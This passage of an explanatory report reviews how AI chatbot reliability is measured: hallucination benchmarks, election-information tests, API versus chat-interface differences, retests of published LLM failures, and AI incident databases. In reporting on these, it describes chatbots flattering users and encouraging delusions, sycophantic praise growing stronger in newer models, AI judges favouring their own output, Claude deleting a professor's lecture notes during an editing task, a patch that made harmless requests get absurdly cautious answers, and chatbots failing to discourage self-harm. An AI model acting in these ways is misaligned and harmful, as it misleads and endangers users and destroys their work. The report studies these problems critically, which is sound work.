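| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |

Web search halved the average for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Opus on programming. Search removed most of the invented references but did less to make models report their sources correctly. On research questions, 52% of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support in the source. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available in that format.

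A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to a paper that doesn't contain it, so these rates are not the share of statements that are false. The average combines a share of claims in three subjects with a share of responses in the fourth. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two humans. That check covered only ten responses, all on research questions.

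The choice of questions also raises the error rates. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, which models are unlikely to have learned much about. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models often abstained when asked about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure real items appear in the training data just enough to make a guess worthwhile. A test built on made-up items would therefore make the same models look more careful.

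*HalluWorld* (2026) includes an even more selective set of questions. It covers twelve test conditions, and in each one at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best on this subset but still hallucinated 15.5% of the time, partly because the conditions were chosen for their high hallucination rates.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which would make about 1,540 answers per chatbot. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

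Full Fact found that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

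Two people who test a chatbot a day apart may get different results, and daily testing can help explain why. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 14 of 70 days. If those days are scattered, the likely cause is randomness in the model or its search results. If they are the first 14, probably either the company updated the system or a better web page appeared. The error rate is 20% in both cases, but the chatbot has improved only in the second.

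The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it can't show how often chatbots are wrong in general. In a separate check in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published corrections.

### Developer interfaces and chat interfaces

Most researchers send questions to a chatbot's underlying model through an API, an interface that lets software call the model directly, because this is cheaper and easier to automate than typing them into the chatbot's website. The website may add its own instructions, filters and sources of information. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now had a direct supply of voting information compiled with election officials, which a test of the underlying model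 alone would miss.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues measured how much ChatGPT's behaviour differs between the API and the chat interface. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, covering 14 scenarios with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both. Another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants graded each reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, and good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

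ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat interface was worse. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o had about three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, it would have had about six times as much or more, so someone who tested only the API would have seen roughly twice the improvement that users got.

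The same API model also reversed its behaviour when the researchers retested it two months later, although its name had not changed. The study is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). It concerns conduct in long conversations, not factual accuracy, so the difference may not be the same size for factual questions. But it is a good reason not to assume that API results match a chatbot's, or even that they differ from a chatbot's in a predictable direction.

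### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported interim results for seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey Digital, which did the research for the nonprofit, took questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close American races.

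In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim. A journalist could take any of these four figures as the error rate.

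The average also hides large differences between services. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If the sample had equally many answers from each service, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Most voters would ask only one of the seven chatbots, so the 13.9% average describes hardly anyone's experience.

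Abstention also complicates these results. On questions asked in both languages, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Voters who get a refusal aren't misinformed about a deadline, but they still don't learn when it is.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them similar. Kirgis and colleagues' results make Anthropic's objection plausible in principle, but the nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence about Claude on these questions. Publishing that comparison would help resolve the disagreement.

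OpenAI called the experiment unrepresentative because it "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". This is a weak objection to questions taken from common Google searches, though it fairly describes a separate test in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

The October figures are not final. In December, Gardner and Chambers (2026) presented the completed study, based on 312,734 answers, in *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*.

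Other election tests produced much higher failure rates because they defined failure more broadly or set harder tasks. A Forum AI study, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, gave six chatbots the harder task of listing every race and candidate for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to identify an address's congressional district 48% of the time.

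### Which series can show a trend

The falling error rates across election tests can't be read as a trend of rapid progress, because the questions, graders and definitions of an error all differed. *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that experts rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. In September 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated. The October figure was 13.9%. The 2024 researchers also tested the models only through developer interfaces.

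Keeping the questions fixed does not always make error rates comparable over time. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study, especially for election queries. Google can't misstate a deadline when it only lists links, so its error rate could fall without its system getting any better at answering.

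The original version of AA-Omniscience is one of the better series because successive models answered the same 6,000 questions. When it launched in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the best score was 44. The firm changed the AI grader in August, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, which includes this test, so the new grader is unlikely to explain a rise of almost 40 points.

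Models also began to guess less often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at max effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Wrong answers, as a share of all questions, must therefore have fallen by more than 40%.

HalluHard shows improvement over a shorter period. Without reasoning or web search, the average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released that December. With reasoning, it fell from 64.8% to 53.8%. But more reasoning did not always lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so a comparison between models also has to hold the effort setting constant.

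Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from the two versions of AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Claude Fable still scored higher: version 5.1 of the model had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on the old test, and version 5.2 had 79% and 67 on the new one, both at max effort. Its wrong answers fell from about 24 to 12 per 100 questions, while its hallucination rate fell less, from about 73% to 57%. Most of the drop in errors therefore came from knowing more answers, and a smaller part from guessing less often.

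## Published failures tested again on newer models

Few of the failures people remember have been measured more than once. A researcher describes one in a paper, and others cite it for years while the model that produced it goes out of use. To find out whether the failure still happens, someone has to run the old test on new models.

### Fifty findings and twenty models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs). The two Stanford researchers ran each paper's set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models range from small to large, and include both closed models and ones that anyone can download. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to a Russian news article about the study (Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят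 всё больше*).

The original papers measured different things, so Queen and Zou expressed each result as a relative effect size, e. A value of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the paper, and 0 means that it has disappeared. For example, if a paper reported that a chatbot gave up a correct answer in 50% of cases when the user objected, and newer models do so in 10%, e is 0.2. For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend line to the models' results by release date and took its value on 30 September 2026. They called a finding expired if that value was 0.2 or less.

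| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of long texts; giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse; trouble with questions that combine two facts; invented software packages; jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
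| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | AI judges' preference for their own output; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

The reversal curse is a model's failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Social biases and hallucinations about niche subjects have also weakened but not disappeared.

Most of the expired findings describe tasks that older models could not do and newer ones can. Others concern invented references, which the latest leading models rarely produce, and conduct, such as leaking private details from meeting summaries. For one expired finding, a preference for abstracts written by AI, the fitted trend now shows the opposite preference rather than neutrality.

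The differences between topics are too small to conclude much from. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Both rates are a little over half, compared with 44% overall, but one or two different verdicts would remove the gap.

### How long the findings lasted

Accounts of the study give two figures, 15 months and 16 months, which measure different things. Queen and Zou say that most of the findings no longer held, or had substantially diminished, within 15 months of publication. Gubailovsky gives 16 months as the average life of only the expired findings, measured from publication until the effect fell to a fifth of its original strength.

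Neither figure measures how long findings last on average. The 16-month average leaves out the 28 findings that have not expired, some of which may never expire. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication, so the typical finding takes more than two years to expire. Turner (2026) therefore exaggerates in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, by saying that most of the claims stop being true after a few months.

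The average also covers a wide range. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after a paper described the problem, while their stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The expiry dates are approximate because they depend on a fitted line, and the panel has no models from the right period for failures that faded before July 2024.

### From expired findings to progress

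A failure can still be common after the finding has expired. If a paper found a failure in 90% of cases, the finding expires when the rate falls to 18%, which most users would still consider terrible. A failure that fell from 5% of cases to 1.5% would count only as weakened, since 1.5 is 30% of 5. The verdicts describe change relative to the original paper, so anyone choosing a model also needs to know the current failure rate.

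A trend line can also hide a failure that persists in individual models. Suppose five models come out in the same month, four without the failure and one with 90% of the original effect. Their average e is 0.18, low enough for the finding to expire, but people who use the fifth model would notice hardly any improvement. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an effect can remain strong in some models after the finding has expired. This matters most for users of small or cheap models, who may read that a problem has gone away when their model still has it.

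Retesting famous failures probably makes progress look faster than it is. Developers have an obvious reason to train against failures that embarrass them in public, and obscure failures get less attention. Famous effects also tend to be large, and large first results often shrink when the test is repeated, even if the model hasn't changed, because they were partly due to luck.

Queen and Zou carried out reproduction checks, which should catch some of these cases. But companies withdraw old models so quickly that a full check is often impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its own experiments ended in June 2026 and that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available by mid-August, so nobody could run the study again as designed.

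A list of failures compiled by the end of 2025 also leaves out any that people discovered later. Newer models could avoid every failure on the list and still fail in more ways than older ones. The retests are therefore good evidence that many particular weaknesses have faded, but much weaker evidence that models fail less overall.

### When only the known example gets fixed

Counting the r's in "strawberry" became such a popular test that a model could have learned the answer from its training data. It would then say "three" without being able to count the letters in any other word. A new version of the question, such as one about a different word, would show whether the model had learned to count letters.

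Queen and Zou reached their verdicts using the same set-up as each original paper, and Gubailovsky reports that this included the same prompts. This is the right way to measure change since the paper, because new prompts might be easier or harder than the old ones. However, it does not show how much of the improvement carries over to questions that developers have not seen.

A company could train a model on a handful of published trick questions, but there are far too many possible sums in other number bases for memorisation to help much. A newer model's success where older ones failed is therefore better evidence of a real gain in ability when the original finding involved many different test items than when it depended on one famous prompt.

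Shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a user got it to produce racist and sexist criteria for judging who was a good scientist. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI quickly added a patch, after which ChatGPT answered the same prompt by stating firmly that race and gender should play no part. A retest with that prompt would have been a complete success, but the fix was narrow. People still got round it by asking indirectly, and some harmless requests now got absurdly cautious answers.

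In early 2025, Marcus reported in *ChatGPT in Shambles* that he had asked the free version of ChatGPT to list Canada's provinces with the number of vowels in each name. It gave British Columbia nine vowels instead of six and, when asked to check its work, counted the h in "Northwest" as a vowel. This was one session with one model, and according to Queen and Zou's trend line, newer models no longer fail at letter counting. Asking the 2026 models the same vowel question would be an easy way to see how far that improvement extends.

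More systematic tests with variants also give reason for caution. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues use natural variations of simple problems to look for poor generalisation, including in models that reason before answering. If a model has learned to solve a problem, changing details that don't affect the method should have little effect on its performance. Princeton's tests of agents on reworded tasks suggest that success on one wording may carry over well in one setting and badly in another.

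Queen and Zou's results contain two pairs of related findings that moved in opposite directions. The first pair concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The finding that models give up correct answers when challenged no longer holds, but their tendency to match praise to the user's preference has strengthened. In the second pair, the preference for AI-written abstracts no longer holds, but AI judges' preference for their own output has strengthened. Someone who had retested only the first finding in each pair might have concluded that the whole problem was solved.

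The findings in each pair may have different causes. A company can train a model to stand by its factual claims without changing how generously it praises a poem. In that case, the label "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and improvement in one is weak evidence of improvement in the others.

### Old models in new papers

Even readers who follow new research mostly see outdated findings, because new papers test old models. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models, and recorded the age of the newest identifiable model in each. The median age was 474 days, or almost 16 months. Where Gabashvili could identify a successor to that model, it was already out in 91% of cases.

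| Year of publication | Median age of newest model | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97% |

The sample is not representative of all AI research. Gabashvili collected it partly from earlier reviews with a medical focus, and about three quarters of the publications concern health. The figure for 2023 is low because ChatGPT was then only a few months old and most of the models people wanted to test were new. A successor's release doesn't make a finding false, since the newer model may have the same weakness.

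The delay still has a large effect on what readers believe about current systems. Suppose a model fails on 40% of one type of question, and the rate halves every year as new models appear. A paper published 474 days after the model's release reports 40%, but the latest model's rate is about 16%. Someone who finds the paper a year later still reads 40%, although the rate has fallen to about 8%. For failures that get worse in newer models, such as flattering praise, old figures make readers too optimistic.

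The median delay grew by 311 days between 2023 and 2025, so the release date of the typical newest model in a paper moved forward by only about 14 months over those two years. People who judged progress by the published evaluations would have thought it much slower than it was, even if every paper was accurate. With a constant delay, they would have seen the right rate of progress, only late. The delay has since stopped growing, so for now it no longer makes progress look slower than it is.

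Turner recommends posting results as preprints before peer review, or skipping review for results that will soon be out of date. Gabashvili's data suggest that this would solve only part of the problem. Preprints tested newer models than journal articles did, but their median lag was still 218 days. Among journal articles published after a successor's release, 81% tested a model that had already been superseded when the journal received the manuscript. Researchers had lost most of the time before then, whether by starting with an old model, spending months on the experiments or submitting to another journal first.

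*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 evaluations and found that the newest model tested was about three weeks old in one paper and more than 600 days old in others. Some of the papers did not give the exact model version or the test date, which makes it hard for readers to correct for the delay.

The delay does the most damage when a headline presents a result about one model as a claim about AI in general. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Turner considers the study well designed, and the paper acknowledges this limitation, but only in its discussion section.

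A September 2026 news release from the University of Arizona, *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, was based on tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two months later, Queen and Zou reported that newer models no longer gave up correct answers when challenged. The two results may well be compatible, because the Arizona researchers pressed their models repeatedly, and a model that withstands one objection might give in to the fifth. But readers of the headline would not learn that some of the models tested were about two years old.

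### Marcus, Davis and Alexander

Before ChatGPT existed, people were already arguing about what it proves when a newer model succeeds where an older one failed. Marcus and Davis had spent years publishing simple questions that language models got wrong. In *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these tasks need true intelligence. A larger model then does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones.

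Alexander's best evidence was that such failures had been disappearing in newer models. By Alexander's count, a later version of GPT-3 clearly succeeded on four of six prompts that the original had failed. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* then reported that GPT-4 had solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. If each failure said to prove that models lack some ability disappears in the next model, the latest failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

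Marcus and Davis argued in Communications of the ACM that errors were inevitable in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another without engaging with meaning. They wrote that ChatGPT could sometimes give correct answers, but not reliably. They cited research showing that language models did better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in the training data, such as 24, than with less common ones, such as 23. A correct answer might therefore reflect a similar example in the training data, and fixing the answer to one question would be little evidence that the model could answer the next.

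For the same reason, they held that no single failure was enough, and they invited the public to contribute to a shared collection of errors. Each entry had to include the model, a description and the text or a screenshot. They left out successes because another site already collected ChatGPT conversations of all kinds. The collection could therefore show the variety of errors but not a failure rate, because it didn't count attempts.

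In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also complained that Alexander had exaggerated his argument into a claim that these failures "prove" purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus had argued that the failures suggest this, which is harder to refute with a list of examples that newer models now get right.

Alexander's bet about image generation was with a reader called Vitor, not with Marcus. Alexander had written that the image generator DALL-E got confused by detailed requests, and he expected a few months of research to solve the problem. Vitor replied that the problem was fundamental, because the confusion came from the lack of an internal model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best image model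 could produce at least one fully correct picture in ten attempts for at least three of the five prompts.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures were not quite right. He claimed victory again in July 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, after OpenAI's image generator had handled all five prompts, and this time Vitor conceded.

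The bet tested capability rather than reliability, because one good picture in ten attempts was enough. A generator that failed each prompt nine times out of ten would have about a 65% chance of getting a given prompt right at least once in ten attempts (its pass@10), and so about a 77% chance of winning the bet. The result shows that Vitor was wrong about what these systems could learn to draw, but not that a user could expect the right picture on the first attempt.

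*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes a different bet that Marcus offered Alexander. Marcus predicted that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He claimed only that particular minor problems would usually disappear with the next update, and he doubted that Marcus wanted to dispute this. They disagreed less about the facts than the exchange suggests, because known failures could keep disappearing while experts continued to find new ones.

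The 2026 retests support Alexander on known failures, but not on how quickly they would be fixed. Old failures have expired in counting and arithmetic, among other skills, and Marcus and Davis had used these two as leading examples of ChatGPT's errors. Alexander expected DALL-E's problems to take a few months to fix, but the findings about language models that have expired took 16 months on average, and more than half of the 50 have not expired. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from making models larger, because developers have made other changes since 2022. For example, many newer models reason at length before answering.

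Marcus and Davis's claim that such errors were inevitable looks wrong for simple counting and arithmetic, unless the fixes are much narrower than the retests suggest. Their broader claim that language models would keep inventing things has held up better. Models now hallucinate less about niche subjects and invent fewer software packages, but they still do both, and even models with web search often hallucinated on HalluHard's difficult questions.

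Queen and Zou started from a list of old failures, so their design can't show whether new ones are still easy to find. Individual examples can't show this either. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes a sliding puzzle in which Claude made pieces vanish and reappear, and failed to notice this when asked to check a move. Neither this example nor Marcus's session with the vowels includes a count of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

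A better test would measure how much effort it takes to find an error. The same group of testers could spend one day with each new model, using only questions they had not published, and record how many they tried and how many failed. If they needed 5 attempts to find an elementary error in one model and 500 in a later one, Marcus would still win a bet that errors exist, but the later model would be far more dependable. Alexander has since put the simpler version to forecasters in *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?*, where a yes would be compatible with either number of attempts.

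## Incident databases and news coverage

Nobody can retest a failure unless someone has recorded it. Most records of failures in everyday use come from journalists, whose stories incident databases collect and count. An incident is an event that links an AI system to harm, though each database defines the term slightly differently.

### Two databases with very different counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) launched in 2020. Contributors send in links, mostly to news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors submit articles they come across rather than searching systematically.

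The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated alternative. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.

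| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the entries | Contributors and human editors | Language models |
| Recent counts | 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | 435 incidents in January 2026, a record; six-month average of 326 a month |
| Running total | 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards by 12 November 2026 |

The yearly and monthly counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At 326 a month, the OECD monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, almost eleven times AIID's total for 2025. The gap is wider for incidents involving children. Of the 1,331 that Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from AIID.

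The OECD monitor covers more languages but counts more loosely. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story a week later can become a second incident. In September 2026, when the OECD page listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues checked its entries for actual harm that an AI system had contributed to, and merged the duplicates (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). They ended up with 6,129 incidents that weren't already in AIID or AIAAIC, a similar database.

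The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes a lot of ordinary AI news among its hazards. On 9 and 10 November 2026, it listed Norway's limits on new data centres, a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. Only two of 17 consecutive entries from those days concern a generative AI system that misbehaved.

AIID's counts are cleaner, but they reflect what its editors were working on as well as how often incidents occur. According to Atherton, one of the editors, the database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents come from Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase. Of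 the first 120 incidents in the later batch, only 39 are dated between May and July 2026, and one dates from 2020.

Incident counts for earlier years keep growing. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the AI Incident Database's figures for past years may change, so the count of 362 incidents for 2025 may not be final.

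Many entries also have little to do with reliability. Atherton placed 76 of the 148 incidents under scams, influence operations, sexual imagery and other misuse of people's identities or likenesses. In most of these, the AI system probably did what its user wanted. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 499 generative AI incidents, most of which arose from how people used the system and harmed someone other than the user. A voice-cloning tool that works every time is more useful to fraudsters than one that often sounds wrong, so this half of the count could rise because AI has become more reliable.

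### How one failure became an entry

In November 2026 the OECD monitor recorded that Anthropic's Claude, during a routine editing task, had deleted a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. This failure had to pass all six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe to become an entry.

Baude easily noticed the loss because a whole year of notes was missing. If Claude had dropped one paragraph from one lecture, he might not have noticed until he taught the course again, if then. He also knew what to blame, since he had just asked Claude to edit his files. Many failures go unreported because they don't pass this attribution filter, especially in systems whose workings people can't see. For example, someone whose loan application is rejected rarely learns whether a person or a model made the decision.

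Some record of the deletion had to survive, and someone had to make it public. A professor risks little by telling this story, but a law firm that lost a client's files the same way would have good reason to keep quiet. Companies that make or deploy AI systems seldom volunteer such information. Allmendinger and colleagues found that these companies had reported fewer than 2% of incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that when AIID's editors began recording official responses from companies in 2023, they found one for only 5.8% of new incidents.

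For the monitor to capture the story, a news outlet that Event Registry follows then had to cover it. Finally, the case had to be within scope. Baude recovered his files, but the OECD's software still classified the deletion as an incident because the harm had already happened. A student who lost an essay this way would pass the first three filters just as easily, but the story would probably reach only a few friends.

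Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic and new kinds of harm to be the most likely to reach incident databases, especially if AI is clearly responsible and the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Their examples are a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. They give cases of algorithmic bias that emerge through lawsuits a moderate chance of being recorded. They consider slow harms spread over many people the least likely to be recorded, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

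Ordinary wrong answers, which tests of factual questions measure, are also unlikely to reach the databases. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, someone may waste an afternoon, but journalists are unlikely to report it. Harms that build up gradually, such as a loss of critical thinking, face a further obstacle because AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event.

Incident databases may understate repeated failures even when those failures are easy to see. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a small chance of hallucination in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people in much the same way. The database's editors have proposed cataloguing such cases as variants of a known incident. That makes sense for a list of the ways AI can fail, but a failure that happens to ten thousand people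 may then take up no more space than one that happens once.

### What makes a failure news

Most of the qualities that make a failure newsworthy are unrelated to how common it is. The need for novelty even makes common failures less newsworthy, because a newspaper that has covered an error once has less reason to cover the same error again.

Media attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some fall and others fluctuate. But a theme's share can fall even as the number of reports about it grows, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

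The OECD notes that AI incidents appear to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful correction to the rising totals, but the volume of AI news is the wrong denominator. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share of incidents without making any chatbot safer.

Databases and newspapers also influence each other. According to the AI Incident Database, The Guardian relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Such an article describes a trend, but automated monitors can wrongly count it as a new incident. Anyone who then cites both the article and the higher count as evidence of the trend is partly using the same evidence twice.

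Counting the articles attached to each incident in AIID is not a reliable way to correct for media attention, because contributors choose which articles to submit. Richards and colleagues found 4,743 reports for the database's 962 incidents in March 2025, an average of 4.9 per incident, with a range from 1 to 58. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each. One contributor might stop at the first good article about an incident while another adds twenty. The number of articles also doesn't measure how many people read them.

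AIID's later totals show that the average number of submissions per incident can be misleading. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the database gained about 500 incidents but only about 1,120 submissions, or 2.3 per new incident. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, but taken literally they would mean that press interest in each AI failure had halved. A change in how many articles contributors add is at least as likely an explanation.

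The OECD's four-day window creates the opposite problem. When a story stays in the news for months, the monitor may split it into several incidents with a few articles each, so the extra coverage raises the number of incidents instead of the number of articles per incident.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues compared database counts with an estimated failure rate for one serious kind of harm. They asked how many of US users' chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging either or failing to discourage it.

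| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated failure rate | 60% | 33% | down 45% |

Someone who followed either database would have thought the danger was growing rapidly, while the estimated chance of a harmful response in any one conversation nearly halved. Much of the growth in entries came from stories that did not describe a new victim. Of AIID's 12 matches for 2025, three were safety tests, three were stories about general patterns, and six were individual cases. After the researchers removed such stories and duplicates from the OECD's 77 matches, three cases remained, compared with one in 2024.

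Individual cases thus tripled in both databases, as did the number of relevant conversations. With counts this small, the match could easily be luck.

To produce the estimates in the lower half of the table, the researchers started with published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that about 18% were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

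Finally, the researchers needed the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. OpenAI had published how often its models gave "undesired" responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers used these results to estimate the share at 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5's release, and 8% from October, after an update.

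The entire fall in the failure rate comes from these three percentages, and it all happened in the last five months of the two years. The same method gives about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024, 140,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The yearly totals show harm rising by two thirds but don't show the steep drop at the end. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

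The estimates therefore depend heavily on OpenAI's own account of its products. OpenAI decided what counted as an undesired response and tested its models on conversations it described as challenging. A model that fails on 60% of those may do much better in ordinary conversations about the subject, so the figure of 4 million harmful responses could be far too high. OpenAI also gave some results only in charts or relative terms, and published none for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

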